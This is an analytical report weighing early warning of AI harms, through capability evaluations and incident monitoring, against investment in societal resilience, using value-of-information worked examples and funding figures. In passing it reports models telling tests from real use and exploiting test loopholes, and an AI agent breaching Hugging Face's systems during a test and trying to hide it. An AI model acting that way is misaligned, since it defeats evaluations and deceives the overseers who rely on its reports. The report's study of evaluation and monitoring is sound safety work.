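# Valuing early warning of AI failures against investment in societal resilience

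## What early warning and societal resilience mean for AI

Early warning and societal resilience are two ways to limit the damage that artificial intelligence (AI) systems may do if people misuse them or the systems fail. Early warning means finding out sooner that a system is dangerous or that harm has begun. Resilience is the ability of hospitals, power grids, public health services and other parts of society to withstand that harm. Governments, charities and AI companies fund both, and money spent on one is not available for the other.

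Suppose a government has a fixed sum to protect hospitals from cyberattacks in which criminals use AI. It could pay specialists to test each new AI model for skill at breaking into computer networks, so that hospitals have some months' warning before attacks get worse. Or it could pay for hospitals to replace old software, divide their networks so that an intruder in the billing office cannot reach the intensive care unit, and keep copies of patient records offline. The test results are useless to a hospital that cannot act on them. Better hospital systems help even if nobody foresees an attack, but without the tests the government may buy the wrong ones or buy them too late.

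### Early warning

Early warning is information that a harm is likely or has begun, received before people would otherwise have noticed it. For AI, it comes mainly from capability evaluations and incident monitoring. Capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as help carry out a cyberattack. Incident monitoring means collecting and analysing reports of harm or near misses involving AI systems already in use.

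What each can detect depends on how far the harm has progressed. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: a developer creates a capability, the capability becomes available to users, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. In the hospital case, a company trains a model that is good at finding flaws in software. The model goes on sale, or a rival releases one like it. A criminal group uses it to attack a hospital's remote login system, gets in and locks the patient records. The hospital then cancels operations and sends ambulances elsewhere.

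A capability evaluation can reveal a dangerous capability before a model is released. It shows what the model can do under test, but not who will use it, against which target or when. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts, that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so an evaluation could miss a dangerous capability. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that reports of computing use and a register of large training runs would indicate, even before evaluation, where new capabilities are likely to appear. After release, data on who is using a model, and for what, can show where harmful use is most likely.

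Incident monitoring can give a warning only after something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. In a series of cyberattacks on hospitals, the first hospital may already have lost its records by then, so the warning helps only the others. The advantage of monitoring is that its evidence comes from real events rather than test scores, but those events are hard to trace to AI. Bernardi and colleagues note that AI's role in a harm is often far more indirect and diffuse than smoking's role in disease. A hospital's logs, for example, may show that someone broke in but not whether the attacker used an AI model.

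Testing an AI system can itself cause an incident. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), an AI agent belonging to OpenAI breached the systems of the open-source platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 and tried to hide what it had done.

How much a warning helps depends first on its lead time, the time between a usable warning and when the harm arrives or becomes much harder to limit. When a warning comes from evaluating the newest model, lead time depends largely on how long a capability takes to spread from the most advanced models to wide availability. AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval the adaptation buffer. The release of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, can permanently end this interval because the developer cannot undo the release.

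An alarm's accuracy is measured by its hit rate, the share of real threats that set it off, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless periods in which it goes off. Lead time and accuracy both affect the value of information, which is how much better the expected outcome is when someone decides with a piece of information than without it.

### Societal resilience

Bengio and colleagues define resilience as the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and other harms from general-purpose AI, which is AI that can do many kinds of task. Their examples for cyberattacks apply easily to a hospital. It resists an attack by asking staff for a second proof of identity at login. It absorbs one by cutting off the infected part of its network while backup systems run critical functions. It recovers by rebuilding its records from offline copies, without paying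 a ransom. Adaptation comes afterwards and often from outside the hospital, for instance when a government rewards better security or has hospitals report attacks to a body that can learn from them.

Bernardi and colleagues classify measures differently, by the point at which each one interrupts the path to harm. Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal uses AI to write messages that trick particular employees into giving away access.

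Measures that *avoid* harm make the dangerous use harder or less worthwhile. For example, a company can keep its staff's names and contact details away from criminals, and a state can make the threat of punishment credible. Measures that *defend* assume that criminals will send the messages anyway and make them less likely to succeed, as when software warns an employee that a message looks suspicious. Measures that *remedy* limit the harm after an attack succeeds. For attacks on critical infrastructure, the paper's examples include backup power for hospitals.

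The division also applies when there is no attacker. In another of the paper's cases, a society gradually hands important decisions to AI systems until no person can oversee them. Regulators could avoid this by limiting automation in high-stakes work, defend against it by requiring human approval of certain decisions, and remedy it by removing a harmful system from its role.

The two works define adaptation and resilience differently. Bengio and colleagues treat adaptation as one of the four parts of resilience. Bernardi and colleagues use adaptation to mean all activity that reduces harm from AI capabilities that have already spread, and resilience to mean a society's capacity to adapt. They argue from this framework that adaptation deserves more effort than it gets. Bengio and colleagues are more reserved, and report little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against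 AI harms.

The distinction between standing defences and triggered responses matters more than either list for dividing money between warning and resilience. A standing defence is a protective measure that works whether or not anyone is warned, such as secure software or clean indoor air. A triggered response is a measure that people take only after a warning, such as shutting down part of a network or quarantining travellers. The second login check is a standing defence. An example of a triggered response is an emergency software fix that a hospital installs the night after another hospital reports an attack.

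Triggered responses tie resilience to early warning, because a quarantine plan is useless if no warning sets it off, and a warning has very little value without a plan for responding to it. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that looks for new pathogens by reading the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs, said in August 2026 that "Detection is only worthwhile if it's fast enough to trigger an effective response." At the time, its system took fourteen days to get from sample to usable result, and SecureBio was aiming for three.

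Standing defences work without a warning once they are built, but a warning that comes early enough can inform the decision to build them. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread and invested in hardening infrastructure before that happened.

Measures also differ in how many threats they cover. Screening orders for synthetic DNA guards against one kind of attack, in which someone buys the material to make a dangerous virus. A hospital's backup generator helps after a cyberattack, a storm or an ordinary power failure. A government that cannot tell which threat is coming has more reason to buy the generator. Narrow measures depend more on early warning, because someone has to know which threat to prepare for.

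### Where the border runs

Many people who write about resilience would count early warning as part of it. Bengio and colleagues list early detection networks for biological agents among the ways of absorbing an attack, and independent audits of AI models before release among the ways of resisting harm in general. Bernardi and colleagues describe resilience as the capacity to keep repeating a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out and measuring the results, so warning is the first step. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to their paper, places capability evaluations and the monitoring of deployed systems in that step.

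Funders do not separate early warning from resilience any more sharply. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, invites proposals for pathogen detection, clean air and protective equipment under one biosecurity programme. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that holds about a quarter of OpenAI, groups even more under its resilience programme, which is headed by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. His *Resilience in the age of AI*, from mid-2026, lists the programme's four areas as biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. The work on models includes support for independent institutions that evaluate them. The biological work includes early detection of outbreaks, protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medicines.

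The broad usage makes sense because a society can do little about failures it hasn't noticed. But when detection and response share a name, it is impossible to ask how to divide the money between them. In what follows, early warning therefore means detection, and resilience means whatever reduces harm once it is under way, including defences put in place years before. For example, a sensor that spots an intruder on a hospital's network is early warning, while the automatic shutdown it triggers is resilience, even if one company sells them as a single product.

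DNA screening is harder to classify because it both identifies suspicious customers and stops sales to them. This report counts it as resilience, since its main effect is to block orders.

A developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, release it in stages or decide not to build it. Bernardi and colleagues call these capability-modifying interventions. They are neither early warning nor societal resilience, but they affect the value of a warning because a bad test result can lead a developer to hold a model back, in which case the hospital doesn't need to do anything.

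### Current spending

The OpenAI Foundation has made the largest pledge, but the sum it announced is far larger than what anyone has received. In late 2025 it committed a combined $25 billion to health research and AI resilience. That December, The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* pointed out that the Foundation had not said how quickly it would give the money away. In March 2026 its board chair, Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across life sciences, jobs, resilience and community programmes. By the middle of the year, Zaremba wrote, the resilience programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants, roughly an eighth of the planned $1 billion.

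It is also less than 0.1% of the Foundation's assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times, puts the Foundation's stake in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and its grants that year at about $41 million. Giving has since sped up. TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, reported in December 2026 that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments across all its programmes over the previous eight months, and had paid out several hundred million dollars.

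OpenAI the company announced a separate programme, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, in September 2026 and valued it at $1 billion. That sum consists of subsidised access to OpenAI's security tools, training and technical support, so its worth depends partly on how OpenAI prices its products. The programme addresses a real shortage, since operators of critical services have long lacked the budget, staff and time to improve their defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). It is less clear whether the programme will do much for hospitals. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes a pilot with an information-sharing centre that serves thousands of public bodies, including public hospitals, but OpenAI has not said how many defenders are in the first group.

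Several smaller programmes are easier to place on one side or the other. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and philanthropies set up in late 2023, supports safety research and independent evaluations. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a study of how well AI models' test scores track real capabilities in a biology laboratory. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and has also offered seed grants of up to £200,000 each for projects that protect societal systems.

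| Programme | Sum | Side of the border | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience grants | over $130 million | both | Zaremba |
| OpenAI Foundation, grant for outbreak detection (possibly part of the sum above) | $17.2 million | early warning | SecureBio |
| AI Safety Fund | over $10 million | partly early warning | Frontier Model Forum |
| Hewlett Foundation, study of AI test scores | $3.4 million | early warning | UVA School of Data Science |
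| UK AI Security Institute, seed grants | up to £4 million | mainly resilience | Bengio and colleagues |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, Societal Resilience Fund | $2 million | mainly resilience | Bengio and colleagues |
| OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion, largely in subsidised services | mainly resilience | The Straits Times |

Bengio and colleagues call the known investments in resilience small beside overall investment in AI, and mention that private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024 alone. That comparison is reasonable, but the table doesn't show that resilience gets far more money than early warning, because its sums cover different periods and some are only promises. The sums also leave out what governments pay to run their testing institutes and what AI companies spend on testing their own models, which together are probably most of the spending on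 early warning. On the resilience side, they omit hospitals' ordinary budgets for computer security and public health agencies' budgets for outbreaks, which nobody labels as AI spending although they would fund much of the response to an AI-assisted attack.

More figures are available for climate policy. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. The sums in the table are not enough to calculate a comparable share for AI. Even with a reliable share, the government with the hospital budget would still need an estimate of how much harm the next million would prevent if spent on early warning, and how much if spent on resilience.

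## How to calculate what a warning and a defence are worth

Since the 1960s, decision theory has had a method for calculating the value of information, which can be used to value a warning. The same calculation can be done for a standing defence, so a government can compare the two in dollars.

### The value of information

In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, first published in 1961, Raiffa and Schlaifer (2000) set out to make the theory of utility and subjective probability usable for ordinary sampling problems. For example, a factory manager deciding whether to accept a batch of parts can test ten or a hundred. The larger sample costs more but makes a mistake less likely, so the manager has to know what the extra tests are worth before deciding how many parts to test.

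Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* gives an example in which the information is a single number. A construction company is bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder, without knowing what its rivals will bid. Its best bid balances the chance of winning against the profit if it wins. Howard then supposes that a clairvoyant offers to reveal the lowest rival bid. If that bid is above the company's expected costs, the company can bid just under it and win. If it is below those costs, the company doesn't bid. The most the company should pay the clairvoyant is the difference between its average profit with this knowledge and its average profit without it.

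This difference is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI. For a choice among actions *a*, when the true state of the world is *θ* and the payoff is *u*(*a*, *θ*), the formula is:

EVPI = E[max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *θ*)] − max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *θ*)]

The two terms differ only in the order of the steps. In the first, the decision maker picks the best action for each state and then averages over the states. In the second, the decision maker averages over the states first and then picks a single action for all the states. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* credits the measure to Raiffa and Schlaifer and lists its uses in ecology, including deciding when to stop monitoring and act.

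Real tests and sensors are imperfect, so the decision maker sees only a signal, revises the probabilities and then picks the best action. The same subtraction then gives the expected value of sample information. This value can't exceed the EVPI, which *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes as an upper bound on the expected value of new information. Subtracting the cost of collecting the information gives the expected net gain of sampling.

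The value of information also can't fall below zero, because a decision maker is free to ignore it. It is zero when every possible result would lead to the same choice. In the guide's example, a health policy is worth adopting if it averts more than 500 strokes. Suppose the present estimate is 900, and a proposed study could only move it to between 700 and 1,100. The authority would adopt the policy whatever the result, so in this framework the study is worth nothing, even if epidemiologists might learn a good deal from it.

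### A worked example

Suppose a country has a 10% chance each year of a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks on its hospitals, and that such a wave would cost $100 billion. (All figures here are invented.) The government can order an emergency response, in which hospitals shut off remote access, install urgent fixes and bring in extra staff. The response costs $4 billion whether or not an attack comes. If one comes, the response cuts the loss from $100 billion to $40 billion.

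With no information about which years are dangerous, the government can either do nothing or respond every year. Doing nothing costs 10% of 100, which is 10. Responding every year costs 4 plus 10% of 40, which is 8, so the government should respond every year.

With perfect information, the government would respond only in years with an attack, so it would pay 44 in one year out of ten, or 4.4 a year on average. Perfect information is therefore worth 8 minus 4.4, or 3.6 a year, and no monitoring programme can be worth more than that as long as the government's response stays the same.

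Now suppose that it can buy a monitoring system with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and that it responds whenever the alarm goes off.

| Year | Chance | Cost | Chance × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, alarm | 8% | 44 | 3.52 |
| Attack, no alarm | 2% | 100 | 2.00 |
| No attack, alarm | 9% | 4 | 0.36 |
| No attack, no alarm | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 5.88 |

The system reduces the yearly cost from 8 to 5.88, so it is worth 2.12 a year. More than half of its alarms are false, but it still provides well over half the value of perfect information because a false alarm costs only 4.

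The warning's value of 2.12 comes from years without an alarm, when the government can skip its response. It was already responding every year, so an alarm doesn't change what it does. The response costs 4 and saves 60 if there is an attack, so it is worthwhile only when the chance of an attack is above 6.7%. When there is no alarm, that chance drops from 10% to about 2.4%. Skipping the response saves 4 in the 83% of years without an alarm, which averages 3.32 a year, and loses an extra 60 in the 2% of years when an attack comes without an alarm, which averages 1.2. The difference is 2.12.

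With a hit rate of only 40%, the chance of an attack would still be 6.9% when the system gave no warning. The government would therefore keep responding every year, with or without a warning, so the system would be worth nothing to it.

The results change if the government can't respond every year. Hospitals, for example, can shut off remote access for a week, but perhaps not permanently. The best policy without information is then to do nothing, at a cost of 10, and the same monitoring system is worth 4.12. Even the system with the 40% hit rate is worth 1.88. Valuing a warning therefore requires first establishing what people would do without it.

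In the example so far, the government has acted on every alarm. If it acts on only half of them, the yearly cost is 7.94, halfway between 5.88 (acting on every alarm) and 10 (never acting). Compared with responding every year, the warning system is then worth 0.06, or $60 million, which is less than a national monitoring programme might cost to run. Where responding every year is impossible, the system is still worth 2.06. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the practical value of capability evaluations likewise depends on whether their findings inform deployment decisions, and that other priorities may override an accurate result.

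A late warning also loses much of its value. Suppose the alarm comes when attackers are already inside many of the hospitals, so the response cuts the loss only to 80. A caught attack then costs 84, the yearly total is 9.08, and the system is worth 0.92 instead of 4.12, even though its hit rate and false alarm rate haven't changed. A government that could respond every year, before any attack, would have no use for such a late warning system.

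*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) applies the method to AI on a much smaller scale. It deals with software that monitors an AI agent, predicts whether the agent will fail, and can stop it and restart the task. The value of an alarm depends on the monitor's hit rate, its false alarm rate, and how likely the restart is to succeed. If restarts never succeed, a monitor that predicts failure perfectly adds no successes, although stopping early still saves computing costs. The paper assumes that a restart restores the initial state, which isn't the case for a hospital with locked patient records.

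### When a warning is worth most

A signal that is half as accurate as a perfect one can be worth much less than half as much. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, describes an oil company considering a well that it expects to make $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million. Perfect information about the well would be worth $3.96 million. A seismic survey costs $2 million, and its results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value. For a company that cares only about average profit, Bickel's formula values the survey at about $0.83 million. The company already leans towards drilling, and a weak instrument seldom gives a result discouraging enough to stop it.

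The survey would have been worth more if the decision had been closer. Bickel traces this result to Abraham Mehrez and Alan Stulman, who showed in 1982 that in a choice between two actions, perfect information is worth most when the decision maker is indifferent between them. Others later extended the result to imperfect information. It holds when an action's average payoff changes but the spread of its possible outcomes doesn't.

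Few other general rules hold. Bickel lists counterexamples to several that sound obvious, including that information is always more valuable when uncertainty is greater or when more actions are possible. Two sources of information can together be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values, so a funder who has valued a capability evaluation and an incident monitoring system separately can't add the two figures to get their combined value.

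### Adding a standing defence

Suppose the hospitals replace old software and divide their networks, so that any attack does less damage. The emergency response still costs 4 and removes 60% of the remaining loss. The table shows the yearly cost of each policy for three sizes of loss, excluding the price of the defence and the monitoring system.

| Loss from an attack | Do nothing | Respond every year | Follow the alarm | Value of the alarm | Value if responding every year is impossible |
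|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no defence) | 10 | 8 | 5.88 | 2.12 | 4.12 |
| 70 (defence cuts it by 30%) | 7 | 6.8 | 4.32 | 2.48 | 2.68 |
| 40 (defence cuts it by 60%) | 4 | 5.6 | 2.76 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

The moderate defence raises the alarm's value from 2.12 to 2.48, while the strong one lowers it to 1.24. This is because an alarm is most useful when responding every year and doing nothing cost about the same. At a loss of 100, responding every year is clearly better. At 70 the two policies cost almost the same, so without an alarm the government has little basis for choosing between them. They cost exactly the same at a loss of about 67, where the alarm's value peaks at 2.52. With a stronger defence than that, the government does nothing by default, and each further improvement leaves less harm for a warning to prevent. If the defence brought the loss below about 14, a response that costs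 4 wouldn't be justified even after an alarm.

When responding every year is impossible, a standing defence always lowers the value of the alarm. With a loss of *L*, the alarm saves 60% of *L* in the 8% of years when it catches an attack, and it costs 4 in the 17% of years when it goes off:

Value of the alarm = 0.048 × *L* − 0.68

Each 10 that a defence takes off the loss lowers the alarm's value by 0.48, but the defence can still be the better purchase. The moderate defence lowers the yearly cost from 10 to 7 on its own, and from 5.88 to 4.32 if the alarm is already in place.

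Spending that makes officials more likely to act on alarms raises the value of those alarms. It might pay for drills, an emergency fund, or the legal work of giving someone authority to disconnect a hospital at night. When responding every year is impossible, the alarm is worth 4.12 multiplied by the share of alarms that lead to a response, so going from half to all of them doubles its value from 2.06 to 4.12. Drills and emergency funds are resilience spending, just as new software is, so the common claim that a resilient society needs less warning is true of only some resilience spending.

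### Dividing the money

The rule for dividing a budget is to move money to wherever the next dollar prevents more expected harm, until the last dollar in each use prevents the same amount. Economists call this equalising marginal returns. A use should get nothing if even its first dollar would prevent less expected harm than the last dollar spent on another use.

The worked example gives the benefit side of the calculation. The next table shows how many millions of dollars a year an improvement of one percentage point saves when responding every year is impossible.

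| Improvement of one percentage point | Officials act on half the alarms | Officials act on all alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Higher hit rate | 28 | 56 |
| Lower false alarm rate | 18 | 36 |
| More alarms leading to a response | 41 | not applicable |
| Smaller loss, through a standing defence | 76 | 52 |

To use the table, the government also needs prices. Suppose a point of hit rate costs $30 million a year and a point of standing defence costs $60 million. If officials ignore half the alarms, the defence is worth more than it costs, but better detection isn't. If they act on every alarm, better detection is worth almost twice what it costs, and the defence is no longer worth its price. Prices will also change as the government buys more, since the last few points of hit rate usually cost far more than the first few.

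Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker worked out the corresponding rule for individuals in a 1972 paper, *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*. They defined self-protection as spending that lowers the chance of a loss without changing its size, and self-insurance as spending that lowers the size. A burglar alarm that deters thieves is self-protection, for example, and a safe is self-insurance. Ihori and McGuire extended the distinction to whole countries in *National Adversity* (2008).

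Self-protection saves, on average, the reduction in the chance of a loss multiplied by the size of that loss. Self-insurance saves the reduction in the size of the loss multiplied by its chance. Someone who cares only about average cost should spend on each until the last dollar saves one dollar. Each kind of spending therefore makes the other less valuable. Taking one percentage point off the chance of an attack saves 1 when the attack would cost 100, but only 0.4 when defences have cut the loss to 40.

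Early warning can reduce either the chance of an attack or its size. A capability evaluation makes an attack less likely if it leads a developer to hold back a model. Once an attack has begun, an alarm from the first hospital hit can limit its size by letting other hospitals close their remote logins.

Ehrlich and Becker's full model uses utility in place of dollars, so it allows for risk-averse people, for whom doubling a loss more than doubles the harm. Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that such people will spend more on reducing the size of a loss but may spend less on reducing its chance. Money spent on lowering the chance is gone even if the loss happens anyway, which makes the worst outcome slightly worse. A government that is risk-averse about catastrophes therefore has a reason to favour resilience that the worked example leaves out. Risk aversion can also raise the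 value of information. In Bickel's oil example, perfect information is worth $4.90 million to a risk-averse company, against $3.96 million to one that looks only at the average.

Commercial insurance complicates a hospital's own choice. Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, cites Ehrlich and Becker's finding that market insurance replaces self-insurance but may go together with self-protection. A hospital insured against cyberattacks has less reason to pay for backups. But if the insurer charges less to hospitals that are harder to break into, the policy can lead the hospital to spend more on keeping intruders out.

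A more serious difficulty is that attackers choose their targets. Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002), in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, point out that the chance of a loss therefore can't be treated as fixed. Criminals who find one hospital well defended can move on to the next, so adding up each hospital's own benefit from self-protection overstates what the country gains. Measures that limit damage after a break-in have less of this problem, although they too can make a target less attractive to someone who wants a ransom.

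### Prevention, response and resilience

Another way to divide the money is by the layers of defence a disaster has to get through. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Their "resilience" is much narrower than societal resilience, most of which would fall under response. They have no separate layer for early warning, and place scanning for unknown risks under prevention and early detection of damage under response.

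The probability of extinction from a given risk is the product of three terms:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, *g* the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Halving any one of them halves *p*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a funder should compare relative changes and ask which term it can halve the most times for the same money. For example, if *c* is 20%, *g* 50% and *e* 10%, then *p* is 1%. Cutting *c* by five percentage points lowers *p* to 0.75%, but cutting *e* by five points, which halves *e*, lowers *p* to 0.5%.

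A term close to 100% is usually hard to halve. For example, people may be able to deflect a large asteroid, and they can store food in case it hits, but once it has struck they can do little to keep the damage local. The money should therefore go to prevention and resilience.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend funding all three layers when each has a fair chance of stopping the risk, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. They add that spreading the money tends to be best only if the total is large. A small budget may run out while one layer is still the best use of it, so their argument doesn't support splitting a modest grant three ways. They also set aside interactions between layers and don't address how to divide money between different risks. A funder who cares about all the harm from AI, not only extinction, would put more weight on the earlier layers, because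 smaller disasters test them far more often.

The formula also does not show that layers of defence combine differently from the steps of a warning. Each layer can work alone, so the failures multiply, and prevention and resilience still reduce the loss even if response fails completely. A warning needs every step to work, so it is the successes that multiply. In the worked example, the share of the expected loss that the alarm averts is the hit rate times the share of alarms that officials act on times the share of the loss that the response removes, or 0.8 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.48. If any one of the three is near zero, money spent on the other two is wasted. It therefore makes sense to spread money across layers of defence, but within a warning system it is usually better to improve the weakest step first.

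### A model of outbreak surveillance

Public health researchers have taken these calculations further than anyone has for AI. Impalli, Bergland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal sampling frequency and site selection for wastewater and environmental surveillance*, asked how often to test sewage for a pathogen in two places that people travel between, and whether to test in both. Their model adds up three kinds of cost:

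- surveillance, with a fixed sum to set up each site and a further sum for each day of sampling;
- disease, in proportion to the number of people infected by the time of detection;
- false alarms, in proportion to the number of people whose town shuts down for nothing.

They leave out the cost of justified shutdowns, because in the model every outbreak ends in one sooner or later.

They solved a simple version of the model with equations, then ran 100,000 simulated outbreaks for each set of assumptions. Each simulation covered two towns of 5,000 people over 100 days. On each testing day, a town takes ten samples, and the chance that a sample detects the pathogen equals the share of people infected. The costs are in illustrative units and are not estimates for a real disease.

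When the pathogen spreads faster in one of two towns and enough people travel between them, the cheapest plan is to test only in that town, and more often. The other town gets its warning from those tests. If a site costs enough to set up, the cheapest plan is no surveillance.

With a 2% chance of a false positive, the best plan goes back to testing in both towns, and the total cost rises. In that set of runs, shutting down one town by mistake costs as much as 2,500 infections. When Impalli and colleagues required two positive samples out of ten before a shutdown, the cost fell, but when they required three, it rose again. Requiring two positives prevents most false alarms. If ten independent samples each have a 2% chance of a false positive, a healthy town has an 18% chance of at least one positive but less than a 2% chance of at least two. The stricter rule also delays real detections.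 With 5% of the town infected, the chance of catching the outbreak on a given testing day drops from about 40% to 9%. If false positives are frequent enough and shutdowns expensive enough, the towns do better without surveillance.

As each town tests more often, the value of information rises towards the value of perfect information, but the cost of sampling keeps growing, so the net gain is highest at an intermediate frequency. More travel between the towns has no consistent effect on the net gain, because an outbreak that spreads faster is also easier to detect. Each town benefits when the other tests more, which may tempt each to leave the testing to the other. Countries that test AI models are in a similar position, because a British finding about a model sold worldwide is just as useful in France.

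The model favours surveillance by assuming that detection brings an immediate and successful shutdown everywhere. In the hospital example, this would mean that officials act on every alarm and the response prevents all further harm. The main comparison also favours surveillance, because it assumes that without it the disease infects everyone before anybody shuts anything down. This corresponds to the government that does nothing and pays 10, not the one that responds every year and pays 8. An appendix explores a default shutdown at the expected time of arrival. Impalli and colleagues note that the model also undervalues surveillance in one respect, because it counts only avoided infections. They leave out other uses of the data, such as tracking how a virus evolves, because information that isn't tied to a decision is hard to value.

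They also point out that money for surveillance could have gone to measures that reduce disease directly. Their model doesn't include such measures, so it can help a health department decide where to put its sensors, but not whether to buy air filters instead.

### The missing numbers for AI

Every figure in the worked example has a counterpart for AI, but none of the important counterparts is well known. The chance of an attack matters most, and its effect on the alarm's value depends on whether the government can respond every year without a warning. If it can, raising the yearly chance from 10% to 20% lowers the alarm's value from 2.12 to 0.64. Above about 24%, the alarm is worth nothing because the threat justifies responding every year. If the government can't respond every year, the same doubling raises the alarm's value from 4.12 to 8.64. Experts who disagree about the size of the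 threat could therefore also disagree about whether a larger threat justifies spending more on warning.

The hit rate of capability evaluations is almost as uncertain. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that evaluations miss risks from using AI in new domains and for novel tasks, even though companies and governments partly rely on them for major release decisions. Measuring a hit rate requires a list of the dangers that the tests missed, and no such list exists for the newest models.

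*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a 2026 paper on tests in which people try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, explains why a clean result is less reliable evidence than a failure that testers can reproduce. When a harm is rare, a dangerous model is nearly as likely as a safe one to produce a clean result, so that result is weak evidence of safety. A reproduced failure is strong evidence of danger if the testing procedure seldom produces false positives. More trials help, because the rate of harm at which a clean result becomes informative falls in proportion to the number of trials. In the worked example, a government that already responds every year benefits from the alarm only when it does not sound. Evaluations of rare dangers are therefore poorly suited to that government and more useful to one that needs a reason to act.

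False alarms are hard to define. If an evaluation finds a dangerous capability and hospitals respond, but no attack follows, the alarm may have been false or the response may have deterred the attackers. The value of testing is also hard to measure. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that no single measure captures the informational value of an evaluation, and that researchers still need to develop ways to weigh it against the burden, which can include giving access to sensitive parts of a model or interrupting its service.

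The time a test takes also matters. Toxicologists face a similar choice between quick and thorough tests, and *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* accounts for both the price and the duration of a test. A similar calculation for AI would require an estimate of how much harm each week of delay allows. Researchers have estimated what a day's warning of an outbreak saves, but there is no comparable record for AI-assisted attacks.

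The example also assumes that each year independently has the same 10% chance of an attack. But an open-weight model that is good at breaking into hospitals stays available, so one evaluation may be informative about the risk over many years. In that case, it may be better to build a standing defence than to order an emergency response, and the warning is worth whatever starting the defence earlier saves.

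A government that doesn't know all the inputs can still use the method to work out what would have to be true for a purchase to pay for itself. Suppose the monitoring system in the example costs $500 million a year. If responding every year is impossible, the system pays for itself if officials act on at least 12% of its alarms. If responding every year is possible, they have to act on at least 61%.

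## The case for putting early warning first

People who would fund early warning first usually agree that society also needs defences. They argue that a government should first find out which dangers are real, because that knowledge costs relatively little and makes later spending more effective. The argument assumes that warnings about AI are early and accurate enough to be useful.

AI could do harm in more ways than any budget can cover. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary safety rules of the AI company Anthropic, covers systems that help people make chemical or biological weapons, systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and systems that greatly speed up research on weapons, energy, robotics or AI itself. A defence against one danger may not help with another, as when cleaner indoor air protects people from airborne pathogens but not from hackers.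 But many of these dangers would first appear in the newest models of a few developers, so testers can look for them in the same place. Testing works less well for dangers that nobody has thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that most scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

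Testing is also cheap compared with rebuilding infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger US government testing centre, which would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. In the hospital example, which uses invented figures, an alarm that always led to a response was worth $4.12 billion a year if hospitals couldn't respond every year without one. If a centre costing $155 million a year could provide that alarm, it would pay for itself if officials acted on at least 4% of its warnings. If hospitals could respond every year without an alarm, officials would have to act on at least 52%. But nobody has shown that a testing centre could match the example's hit rate of 80%.

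Evidence can direct later spending and give governments grounds to act. In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre that month than in the previous six months combined. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI and a review of every department's cyber defences. It is hard to tell how much the letter contributed to these decisions, because the work and pensions ministry had just suffered an attack that Burnham suspected AI tools had made possible.

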